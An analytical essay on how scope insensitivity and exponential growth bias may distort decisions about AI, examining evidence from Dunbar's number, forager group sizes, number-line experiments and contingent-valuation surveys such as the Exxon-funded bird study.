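# Human limits in judging large numbers and fast change, and what they mean for decisions about AI

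## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Psychologists report two errors in how people judge quantities, scope insensitivity and exponential growth bias. Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, is valuing a problem or benefit with little regard to its size, as when a donor offers the same sum to help 2,000 disaster victims as to help 200,000. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period, as closer to linear than it is. A planner with this bias expects something that doubles every year to reach about ten times its starting amount after nine years, but it will reach 512 times that amount. The planner has added the first year's gain nine times (1 + 9 = 10) instead of doubling the amount nine times (2⁹ = 512).

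Both errors come up in debates on artificial intelligence (AI), because a popular AI system affects a great many people and because the technology has changed fast. A common argument runs as follows:

1. Human judgement formed among small groups and slow change.
2. It therefore responds weakly to large numbers and straightens growth curves.
3. Decisions about AI involve large numbers of people and fast growth.
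4. Those decisions should therefore rest less on intuition.

The statements about the human past, present-day judgement and AI are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. The recommendation is a value judgement because it concerns what people ought to do. It also depends on two premises that the list omits. The first is the moral view that concern should grow with the number of people affected, and the second is the empirical claim that whatever replaces intuition would do better. The word "weakly" already implies some of this, because a response is weak only compared with the response somebody thinks correct.

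Most of the argument would hold even if the evolutionary explanation, which has its own evidence, were in doubt. If people today misjudge doubling, a regulator has reason to be careful whatever the cause. The cause probably matters more for choosing a remedy. Better schooling may correct an error that comes from poor schooling, while an evolved error may need calculators and fixed procedures.

### Where the argument comes from

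The argument about growth predates any policy on AI. *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* is a lecture that Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado, first gave in September 1969 and then repeated about every eight and a half days for 36 years. He began it by saying that the greatest shortcoming of the human race is "our inability to understand the exponential ...". His target was the economy, and in the first chapter of *The Essential Exponential!* he calls endless steady growth the centrepiece of the American and world economies and wants people to learn what it leads to. Gupta, who reviewed Bartlett's collected papers, describes the line about the exponential function as the belief that motivated the talks. "Belief" seems the right word, because the line is a teacher's judgment of what the public understands, which a physicist's arithmetic cannot establish.

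Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, applied the same arithmetic to technology in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). While Bartlett argued that steady growth in population and consumption must stop, Kurzweil wanted readers to see how far growth in technology would go. He contrasts an "intuitive linear view" of history, which assumes that the current pace of change will continue, with a "historical exponential view", in which the pace itself rises. As an example, he writes that in 1990 biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome within fifteen years, having just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant rate, the job would take 10,000 years. If the output doubled every year, the running total would pass the whole genome in the fourteenth year.

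In Kurzweil's cases, the growth did continue, so they show that a linear forecast can fail badly but not how often it does. He also describes the opposite mistake, made by investors in the Internet boom of 1997 to 2000, who pushed share prices beyond what even exponential growth could justify. His main explanation for the linear view is that a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so anyone who extends recent experience will draw a straight line. This explanation doesn't depend on our evolutionary past, but Business Insider's *Google's genius futurist has one theory* reports him as going further and holding that humans are linear by nature.

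Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects to applying such curves to history at large. He follows a series of ever shorter doublings through fifteen cycles, after which, about 27 years out, a period of roughly eight hours would contain as much technological change as the whole twentieth century. Bess accepts that exponential patterns persist for a while in isolated areas, such as the density of circuits on a microchip. This distinction matters for the AI argument because "AI progress" can mean either a single measured quantity or the transformation of a whole society.

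The part about large numbers has a separate history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, brought it into the discussion of catastrophic risk. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) draws on experimental research into reproducible errors of reasoning and asks how each might distort thinking about disasters that could end civilisation. Its section on scope neglect describes a study in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds as to save 200,000. The first explanation he gives is that people picture a single exhausted bird, and the feeling this arouses determines how much they offer. That explanation does not involve ancestral group size, and the chapter has no section on exponential growth, so it covers only one of the two errors in the argument.

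Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, extend Yudkowsky's list to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They select the biases that seem relevant and well supported from published lists and describe how each might mislead developers, policymakers or the public. On scope neglect, they point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million regular users within two months of its launch, so any harm from it, such as misinformation, would also spread widely. They recommend that AI organisations estimate how many people a decision affects and compare the cost of each option with its expected benefit.

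Their paper is a literature review that proposes experiments but reports no results from them. For example, they suggest testing whether scope neglect weakens when people imagine that a decision is far in the future or that a distant stranger is making it. The review is therefore a source of hypotheses about AI decisions and does not prove that AI policymakers neglect scope. None of its twenty sections on separate biases deals with exponential growth. In the closest passage, under confirmation bias, they warn that people who have spotted a linear or exponential trend may overlook signs that it is about to flatten.

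More recent writers apply Bartlett's line to AI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, combine it with an idea they take from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that human emotions, intuitions and institutions suit a slow world. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, quote Bartlett and warn that policymakers risk underestimating how fast and disruptive the change will be. Neither team tests whether people who make decisions about AI have the bias.

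### Growth curves and doubling time

Linear growth adds a constant amount each period, and exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor. A logistic curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S shape. In the table, all three quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per period and the exponential one doubles. The logistic one almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100, and its value after *t* periods is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ).

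| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 84 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 98 |

After three periods the exponential and logistic values are within seven per cent of each other, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After nine periods they differ by a factor of six. The planner who expected 10 is wrong on both curves. But a planner who understands doubling and predicts 512 is also badly wrong if growth has a ceiling of 100, and the data from the first three periods would not have clearly shown that ceiling.

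Bartlett cautioned that his estimates of how long fossil fuels would last were not predictions, because production would not really climb exponentially until the fuel ran out and then drop to zero. Kurzweil also has a section on the S-curve in the life of a technology. The dispute over AI is mostly about where the ceiling lies, if there is one, and whether another technique will start a new curve before the old one flattens.

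The doubling time *T* of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double. After time *t*, the quantity is its starting amount multiplied by 2^(*t*/*T*). Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, gives *T* as the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the fractional growth per year, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth per year. A quantity growing at 7 per cent a year therefore doubles every ten years, and the planner's nine doublings would take ninety years.

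A parable of Kurzweil's shows why the last few doublings surprise people. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than one per cent of a lake, and the owner, seeing no danger, goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads 128-fold, and he returns to a covered lake and dead fish. The tiny patches he had seen for months accurately showed how little had happened so far.

For AI, O'Neill and colleagues use a doubling time of about seven months, which they fitted to data for 2019 to 2025 on the difficulty of tasks that AI models can complete four times out of five. At that rate, the measure grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year and about 1,250 in six years, after a little more than ten doublings; the paper gives "over 1000 times". These results depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were four months, there would be eighteen doublings in the same six years, a factor of about 262,000.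 Bartlett's shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate also becomes inaccurate at these speeds when used with yearly percentages. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by 228 per cent a year, but 70 divided by 228 suggests a doubling time of under four months.

O'Neill and colleagues write that AI systems would be over 1,000 times as *capable*, but the data show a doubling in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, which the underlying research expresses as the time a skilled person needs for them. A system that goes from one-hour tasks to thousand-hour tasks need not be a thousand times as useful or as dangerous. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

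### Logarithms, elasticity and expected value

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences, as they do on an ordinary scale, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 million to 100 million. This makes trends easier to read, because exponential growth appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the growth rate, and a logistic curve bends visibly away from that line as it nears its ceiling.

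A logarithmic scale looks like a defect when someone is deciding how much to care. Yudkowsky cites research suggesting that people value human lives on something close to such a scale. If concern rose by one unit with each extra zero in a death toll, a toll of 10 million would score 7 and a toll of 100 million would score 8, so 90 million more deaths would raise concern by only one seventh.

Economists define scope elasticity as the percentage rise in willingness to pay when the quantity at stake rises by one per cent. Willingness to pay is the most a person says they would give, or does give, to obtain or prevent something. An elasticity of 1 means that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the size of the problem, and an elasticity of 0 means that size makes no difference.

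In a survey by Carson and Mitchell, cited by Yudkowsky, the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600-fold, while the average payment people offered to remove it rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about fourfold. Over so wide a range, the elasticity is the ratio of the logarithms, ln 4.03 / ln 608, or about 0.22. At that elasticity, doubling the risk raises the payment by about 16 per cent. The respondents did react to the size of the risk, though far less than in proportion, so "insensitivity" is a slightly misleading term.

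Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky's example is a financial instrument that earns $10 with a probability of 98 per cent and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2 per cent. Its expected value is 0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000, an average loss of $10.20 per round. Yet an investor who holds it for thirty-four rounds has about an even chance of collecting $340 without a single loss. A good record over a short period is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, which is why people concerned with AI risk prefer to calculate the expected value.

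Multiplying an outcome's probability by its value requires first deciding what that value is. If every death counts the same, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad as a thousand certain deaths. Someone who doesn't count every death equally can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree with the result.

### Why a bias needs a standard

Roy-Stang and Davies borrow a definition from evolutionary psychology, in which cognitive biases produce representations "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". This works for the planner, because nine doublings make 512 regardless of intuition. It works less well for the donor, because no fact about the world determines how much one household should give to help 200,000 victims. A broader definition, which covers both cases, is that a cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated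 standard of correctness. Anyone who alleges a bias then has to state the standard, which critics can dispute.

Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 88 undergraduates read a sketch of a politically active woman named Linda. Of these, 89 per cent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This ranking violates probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

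Technology forecasts can also be judged against a standard, but only once the outcomes are known. If an expert predicted slower progress in AI than occurred, that single miss could be bad luck. To show a bias, a researcher needs many forecasts that err in the same direction. Until the outcomes are known, calling a cautious forecaster "linear" assumes that the exponential curve will hold, which is what the two sides disagree about.

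Under the strictest standard, donations should be proportional to the number of victims, so a person who would give $50 for 2,000 victims should give $5,000 for 200,000. Many households could not afford that, so a smaller gift may reflect a limited budget rather than a misjudgment of the disaster's size. A milder standard requires only that people give more when there are more victims. It is easier to argue that a government is biased if it splits a fixed budget equally between two programmes when each dollar spent on one would save a hundred times as many people as a dollar spent on the other.

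## Small groups, slow change and the perception of number

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that suited past environments works badly in a present one. The craving for sugar and fat is a common example. When food was scarce, ancestors who sought out rich foods were more likely to survive and pass the craving on to their children. Many of their descendants now live near shops full of cheap sweets. The explanation has four steps: an ancestral environment, a selection pressure, the resulting trait, and a later change that made the trait harmful.

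An evolutionary explanation of scope insensitivity and exponential growth bias needs the same four steps.

### The argument from ancestral groups

The philosophers Julian Savulescu of Oxford and Ingmar Persson of Gothenburg have made the fullest version of this argument about moral concern. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), a summary of their book of the same name, starts with the environment in which humans evolved. For most of the roughly 150,000 years that humans have existed, they lived in close-knit groups of at most about 150 people, with tools that affected only a few acres. The selection pressure came from competition between groups for scarce resources. Groups whose members helped one another and discouraged free-riding did better than their rivals.

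As a result, according to *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017), people care most about close kin and regular partners, less about acquaintances and hardly at all about strangers. They also care more about the near future than the distant future, probably because the most urgent threats to an ancestor were usually the closest in time. Societies then grew to millions of people, and technology began to affect the whole world and people not yet born. In the 2012 chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, Persson and Savulescu call this "a dangerous mismatch" and include "our numbness to the suffering of great numbers" among the things people must overcome. Their main examples are climate change, global poverty and weapons of mass destruction.

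Natural selection plausibly favoured favouritism towards kin and partners, but Persson and Savulescu name no advantage that numbness to numbers gave our ancestors. They class this numbness as hard-wired, meaning a genetically based trait that appears in normal social conditions, and observe that one person suffering in front of us can arouse as much sympathy as a mass of sufferers. The twin study they cite for a genetic basis concerns fairness. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Identical twins resembled each other in what they offered and accepted, and fraternal twins did not. The game does not test how people respond to larger numbers of victims.

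A defender could reply that the trait needed no advantage. If nobody could help more than a few dozen people, then someone whose sympathy kept growing up to a million victims would have left no more children than anyone else, so selection would never have produced such sympathy. This is a reasonable guess about why an ability is missing, but it predicts failures only for groups larger than those our ancestors knew. They must often have met both one person in distress and eight, so the guess can't explain why someone today would feel no more for eight than for one.

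The argument about slow change has a similar gap. A bias towards the near future is a different error from treating exponential growth as linear. The planner could care a great deal about the ninth year and still expect 10 instead of 512, or calculate 512 correctly and not care about that year at all. Savulescu and Persson write that the pace of scientific change is exponential and that human moral dispositions have barely changed, but they do not argue that people miscalculate exponential growth. Anyone who wants to explain that error by evolution has to add that our ancestors rarely met a quantity that kept doubling long enough for the mistake to harm them.

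Philosophers who accept the evolutionary account still disagree about how much it constrains people now. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that certain water fleas grow only if they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. On this view, people who grow up in safe and prosperous conditions become more inclusive, and social reform can bring about most of the change needed. Persson and Savulescu reply that the comparison covers only some of the traits. Nepotism is common among rich and secure people, and when people neglect their own old age, it is not because they see their future selves as a threat. The same reply applies to numbers, since the absence of an enemy does not make harm to a million people feel worse than harm to a thousand.

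Persson and Savulescu think evolution limits how strongly people are motivated to act on moral principles, but they propose no significant evolutionary limit on the principles people can accept or write into law. Powell and Buchanan point out that institutions can get people to act as if foreigners had equal worth even when they feel no love for them. Persson and Savulescu answer that voters must first elect politicians who will propose such institutions. Both sides therefore allow that a law could give every victim equal weight, whatever its drafters felt.

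### Dunbar's number

Savulescu and Persson's limit of about 150 people matches a figure known as Dunbar's number, after the British evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. He derived it in the early 1990s from other primates. For each kind of primate he took the average group size, *N*, and the neocortex ratio, *C*, which is the volume of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

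log₁₀ *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ *C*

The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of 148. The calculation assumes that relationships make demands on the brain. *Reflecting on Dunbar’s numbers* lists memory, cognitive ability, social motivation and the time available for interaction among the constraints.

The slope is so steep that a 10 per cent higher human ratio would make the predicted group 38 per cent larger. Humans also have a higher ratio than the other primates, so the calculation extends the line beyond the data used to fit it. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, a genetics paper that uses Dunbar's figure, gives his own 95 per cent interval as 100 to 230.

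Supporters also point to the number of contacts people have today. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* gives averages of 153.5 people for Christmas card lists, 134.3 for mobile phone calls in Europe and about 144 for American wedding guest lists. The mean is about 154, although the separate estimates run from 78 to 250. These figures are counts of the people around one individual, whereas the primate data are counts of the members of a group. They also depend on what counts as a contact, since an email network in the same paper has 250 people.

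Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with newer data and methods that allow for the relatedness of species. Two closely related monkey species may have similar brains and similar group sizes because they share an ancestor, so they don't count as two independent observations. Depending on the brain measure, the Bayesian estimates ranged from 69 to 109 people, and the generalized least squares estimates from 16 to 42. The model the team considered the best test of Dunbar's hypothesis gave an average of 69.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 to 292.0.

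One of their supplementary analyses came close to Dunbar's figure, at 134, but its interval ran from 7 to 583. Lindenfors and colleagues conclude that giving any single number is futile. They add that these figures, like Dunbar's original one, estimate an average, so even a precise estimate would not be an upper limit.

The link between groups and brains is uncertain. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) varied the other factors in a statistical model of primate brains. The *p*-value for the size of male groups ranged from 0.039 to 0.780, so a researcher could report either a significant link or none. The result for female groups stayed significant throughout. According to Lindenfors and colleagues, most research on primate societies explains group size by food, predators and mating, without a cognitive limit.

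Human groups may have averaged about 150 people, but the interval is too wide for brain size to establish that they did. Even a firm limit on how many relationships people can maintain would not necessarily limit their understanding of numbers. Someone who can keep up with only 150 people may still understand that 200,000 victims are a hundred times as many as 2,000.

### The size of forager societies

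Direct evidence about foragers, people who live by hunting and gathering, is more useful than extrapolation from monkeys. Their camps are often small. The Hadza of Tanzania, for example, number about 1,000 and live in bands of about 20, but the bands split and merge over the year, so each person knows many people outside their current camp. Bird, Bird and colleagues (2019) argue from such patterns in *Variability in the organization and size of hunter-gatherer groups* that foragers do not live in small-scale societies, because small camps with changing membership can belong to wide social networks.

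Many foragers also worked together in large numbers. *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (Boyd and Richerson, 2022) collects historical and archaeological cases, mostly from North America and Australia. In 1771 the explorer Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people near the Coppermine River in Arctic Canada using a driveline, a long row of markers that steers caribou towards hunters. The Yurok of California needed several hundred men to cut timber for a salmon weir and about 70 to build it. In south-eastern Australia, 800 to 1,000 people gathered at the best places to catch eels, and up to 3,000 met in Queensland to harvest bunya fruit.

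For older sites, archaeologists infer the number of people from what remains. At Olsen-Chubbuck in Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine some 8,500 years ago, and the estimated 57,000 pounds of meat suggest about 150 participants. Foragers also trapped pronghorn, an antelope-like animal, in wooden corrals. One researcher estimated the number of builders from the length of fence, assuming that people built each corral in a single twelve-hour day. The averages were 78 builders for one set of corrals and 143 for another. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed building time, because 11 people working for a week could do the work of 78 people in a day.

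Boyd and Richerson acknowledge that their sample isn't random, because they looked where they expected to find large groups and left out sources without such evidence. Their cases show that mobile foragers could cooperate in groups of hundreds, but not how often the typical forager did. They also report net hunts in the Congo Basin, where the largest parties had a little over 60 people, all from one band. Most of the clear examples of large groups come from the last 12,000 years, too late to have shaped a psychology that all humans share. Earlier evidence is more limited. At Salzgitter-Lebenstedt in Germany, Neanderthals killed many reindeer about 54,000 years ago, probably in a single drive, and the width of the valley suggests a large party.

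The "mismatch hypothesis" that Boyd and Richerson reject differs from the one that Persson and Savulescu defend. The one they reject holds that modern people cooperate with strangers because an instinct formed in bands of 20 or 30 misfires in large societies. Persson and Savulescu use mismatch to explain why people cooperate too little at a global scale. Both accounts assume that ancestral groups were small, so the evidence of large hunts weakens both, but it doesn't refute the selfishness or the numbness that Persson and Savulescu describe.

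The evidence rules out a sharp threshold at 150 people, but a looser version of the small-group premise still holds. Even the Queensland gathering of 3,000 is tiny compared with a modern city, and no forager ever had to choose between a policy affecting two million people and one affecting two hundred million.

The same cases fit the premise of slow change fairly well. People drove bison over Head-Smashed-In, a cliff in Alberta, for about 5,000 years, and hunters in northern Canada have waited for caribou at some of the same river crossings for 6,000 years. New techniques did arrive, such as the bow about 2,000 years ago, but many generations would have lived without seeing their main way of getting food transformed.

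### Whether the past can explain present minds

Knowing how our ancestors lived does not establish which of today's mental traits they passed on. Subrena Smith, a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, uses this point to object to evolutionary psychology in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (Smith, 2019). The field explains present-day minds by the functions that mental mechanisms served in the distant past. It therefore faces what Smith calls the matching problem: researchers must show that a present mechanism corresponds to one that selection favoured in the ancestral environment, descends from it, and has kept the same function. She argues that the field has no way to show these things, which makes it impossible as its practitioners now understand it.

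Her conditions are hard to meet for scope insensitivity. Someone would have to identify the mechanism that governed how Pleistocene people responded to the number of sufferers, although bones and stone tools don't show how much anyone cared. They would then have to show that modern people inherit that mechanism rather than learn their responses in each generation. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung applies the same objection to claims that some mental disorders are mismatches between inherited mechanisms and modern life, so explanations that appeal to mismatch face it too.

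One reply, ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*, distinguishes between whether a hypothesis can be tested and whether it is true. If Smith is right, some of the evidence needed to test these explanations is out of reach, but they could still be true. The idea that the mind is a general learning system is also no more likely to be true just because it is easier to test. The reply also argues that Smith's own account of sound inference in evolutionary biology points to a solution.

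The logical point is correct, but anyone who wants to base a policy on the evolutionary explanation still needs evidence that the explanation is true. Smith's conclusion also seems too sweeping. Biologists can often trace a trait by comparing related species, and a trait that appears in infants, unschooled adults and other animals is more likely to be inherited than one seen only in American survey respondents. There is a good deal of this kind of evidence for the perception of number, but little for numbness to mass suffering.

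### Weber's law and the number line

Humans and many other animals can judge roughly how many things they see or hear without counting. Psychologists call this capacity the approximate number system. It follows Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a person can reliably notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity. Someone who can only just tell 10 dots from 12 will only just tell 100 from about 120, and 1,000 from about 1,200.

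The system works before any schooling. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, found that infants could distinguish 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12.

In the nineteenth century the German physicist Gustav Fechner turned Weber's law into a scale of sensation by assuming that every just-noticeable step feels equally large. If each step multiplies the quantity by 1.2, going from 1 to *n* takes ln *n* / ln 1.2 steps. Doubling a quantity then always adds about 3.8 steps, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. This scale is logarithmic, so it compresses large numbers. Fechner's assumption is open to dispute, because Weber's law would also hold if people represented numbers on an evenly spaced scale with errors that grew in proportion to the number.

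Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, tested the spacing more directly with the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon whose language has few number words and many of whom had little or no schooling. Participants saw a line on a screen with one dot at the left end and ten at the right, and pointed to where other quantities belonged. The middle of the line is 5.5 if the numbers are evenly spaced, and about 3.2, the square root of 10, if they are spaced logarithmically. The Mundurucu placed numbers logarithmically at all ages, whether they saw dots, heard tones or heard number words.

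American adults in the same study spaced small numbers and number words evenly. But they too used logarithmic spacing for larger sets of dots or tones that they couldn't easily count. Schooling had apparently given them a linear way of handling numbers without removing the logarithmic one.

A similar change happens in childhood. In *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, Siegler and Opfer (2003) asked American children and adults to place numerals on a line from 0 to 1,000. Second-graders crowded the larger numbers together near the 1,000 end, while sixth-graders and adults spaced them almost evenly.

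The number line may be a product of schooling. In *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group of Papua New Guinea*, Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012) gave a similar task to unschooled Yupno adults, who understood the numbers but tended to use only the two ends of the line. The Mundurucu results therefore don't prove that every human mind contains a logarithmic number line. This doesn't affect the finding that people need larger gaps to tell larger quantities apart, because that finding comes from experiments without number lines.

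Nobody can perceive a million people at a glance, so decision-makers encounter the large numbers in public policy as words and numerals. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to place numbers on a line from one thousand to one billion. One million belongs about 0.1 per cent of the way along. About half of the participants spaced the numbers correctly, and nearly all the others put one million roughly halfway.

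These participants spaced numbers evenly between one thousand and one million, and evenly again between one million and one billion, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were successive steps in a count. A logarithmic scale would also put one million halfway along the line, but it would not space the numbers on either side evenly. The table gives the position of several numbers under each way of spacing them, as a percentage of the line's length.

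| Number | Even spacing | Logarithmic spacing | Equal steps between number words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 67% | 50.5% |
| 500 million | 50% | 95% | 75% |

The error in Landy and colleagues' study therefore probably comes from vocabulary. Our ancestors had no word for a billion, and nothing about the approximate number system would make 10 million seem almost the same as 1 million when both are compared with a billion. A person who makes this mistake about a budget or a death toll may not know how "million" and "billion" relate in size.

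### What compression predicts about concern and growth

If concern follows the perceived number of victims and that perception is logarithmic, each additional victim raises concern, but by less than the one before. If concern is *k* × ln *n*, one further victim adds about *k*/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows but never reaches it.

Concern that followed such a scale would still rise with the number. In the study that Yudkowsky describes, the offers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds were nearly equal. On a logarithmic scale that starts at one bird, those numbers score 3.3 and 5.3, so concern should be about 61 per cent higher for the larger number. A scale with another starting point would give a different percentage, but always an increase. Something else must have flattened the offers, such as a limited budget or the mental picture that Yudkowsky suggests. The survey on chlorinated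 water looks more like compression, because offers did rise with the risk.

Compression also can't explain a *fall* in concern as a group grows, because a compressed scale still keeps numbers in the right order. Persson and Savulescu claim that one visible sufferer can move us as much as a mass of them, which number perception doesn't predict either. If they are right, the cause is probably attention or emotion.

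Compression also does not produce exponential growth bias on its own, so explaining scope insensitivity through number perception leaves that bias unexplained. A planner who perceived 1, 2, 4 and 8 as equally spaced, as they are on a logarithmic scale, and continued the pattern would predict 16, then 32, and reach 512 after nine years. To reach 10, the planner would have to treat those equal steps as equal amounts, or ignore the pattern and add the first year's gain of 1 every year.

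### What survives without the evolutionary story

Even if the ancestral story is wrong, the experiments on present-day judgement remain valid, because they measure what people do now. The moral side of the argument doesn't depend on that story either. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, point out that Persson and Savulescu identify the harmful traits by looking at present problems such as climate change, without relying on the evolutionary hypothesis.

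Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio also show that appeals to the same ancestral past can be used to support opposite political programmes. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the demand for a just distribution of wealth was a leftover from life in small bands and threatened modern markets. Persson and Savulescu also start from life in small groups, but they want people to care more about global inequality. The ancestral environment does not settle which of them is right, because each had to decide beforehand which features of modern society were worth protecting.

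This would mainly weaken the claim that these errors are hard to change. Persson and Savulescu cite hard-wiring as a reason to research drugs and other biomedical ways of strengthening moral motivation, alongside education and social reform. They expect much of the problem to remain if people rely on reasoning alone. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio object that an evolved trait need not change slowly, since institutions influence how people's dispositions develop.

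The number-line experiments support that objection for arithmetic. The approximate number system is one of the strongest candidates for an inherited trait in this debate, yet sixth-graders space numerals up to 1,000 almost evenly. Confusion over "million" and "billion" is almost certainly learned, and many adults who have been through school still have it. Whether an error is inherited or learned is therefore a poor guide to how easily training will remove it. The experiments don't directly show whether the objection holds for feelings about large numbers of victims, because a person can put 200,000 in the right place on a line and still donate the same amount as for a smaller number.

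## Willingness to pay as a problem grows

Much of the evidence on scope insensitivity comes from environmental economics, where researchers ask people what they would pay to protect birds, lakes or forests. Economists call the method contingent valuation because the answers are contingent on a hypothetical programme. Some researchers ask an open-ended question, such as "What is the most you would pay?" Others hold an imaginary referendum, in which they tell each respondent what the programme would cost them and ask for a yes or no vote. By varying the cost between respondents, they can estimate the average willingness to pay.

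A scope test checks whether that average depends on how much the programme would achieve. Researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, ask each group what they would pay for a different amount of the same good, and compare the answers. Someone asked about 2,000 birds doesn't know that someone else is being asked about 200,000. The survey passes if people would pay more on average for the larger amount and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

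### Why courts needed a price

If an oil spill kills fish, a court can value the lost catch at the market price. It is harder to value the loss to people who will never visit the coast but are glad that it exists unspoiled. Economists call the value these people place on the coast passive-use or non-use value, and it cannot be observed in what people buy. Under rules that the US Department of the Interior issued in 1986, public bodies could claim for passive-use value only where the loss to people who used the resource could not be measured. In 1989 a federal appeals court allowed such claims whenever passive-use value could be reliably measured. In March that year, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil.

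Contingent valuation was the only method available, and it produced very large sums. An average answer of $20, multiplied by 100 million American households, comes to $2 billion. After Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from spills, so it needed to know whether such figures were reliable. It appointed a panel led by the Nobel Prize-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

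In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) concluded that, under strict conditions, a survey could be reliable enough to be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages. They preferred face-to-face interviews and a referendum question. Interviewers had to remind respondents of similar places that the spill had left undamaged, and of the other things their money could buy. Where a design choice was unclear, researchers should choose the option that gave the lower estimate of willingness to pay.

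The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would judge findings unreliable if they showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". Researchers came to call the required demonstration a scope test (Kopp, Smith and colleagues, 1996, *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?*). But the panel did not quantify "inadequate", and economists have argued about it since.

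### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The panel already had evidence of a striking failure of contingent valuation, the bird study that Yudkowsky later cited. Exxon expected the government to use the method against it and had hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine it. The team published its results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). In a preface to the 2010 edition, William Desvousges recalls that a colleague had read in a newspaper that more birds died by landing in waste-oil ponds in the central United States than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The ponds seemed a simple subject, and less emotional than the spill, and Desvousges expected the survey to pass.

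The team recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, far from the ponds, so that few would have any personal use for the birds. Each filled in a questionnaire about a rule that would make owners cover their ponds. In one version the covers would save 2,000 migratory waterfowl a year, in another 20,000 and in the third 200,000. The groups offered to pay an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three.

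The scope elasticity between the smallest and the largest programme is

ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02

At that elasticity, doubling the number of birds raises the payment by about 1.4 per cent. The elasticity is roughly a tenth of the 0.22 in Carson and Mitchell's drinking-water survey. People offered 4 cents a bird for the small programme and less than a twentieth of a cent a bird for the large one.

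In a lesser-known companion experiment with 1,607 people, the same team asked some participants what they would pay for a plan to limit the damage from small oil spills, and asked others about a plan that covered both small and large spills. On the open-ended question, answers were higher for the plan that covered only small spills.

Exxon's funding is a reason to examine the study's design closely. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in the 2010 edition that the company put no pressure on the researchers, while Desvousges recalls that Exxon had circulated a list of research ideas to which they responded. A more specific objection is that the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so someone who attended to the percentages could reasonably have thought the programmes nearly the same. Arrow and colleagues acknowledged this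 objection but still thought the result raised serious questions about whether the answers were rational.

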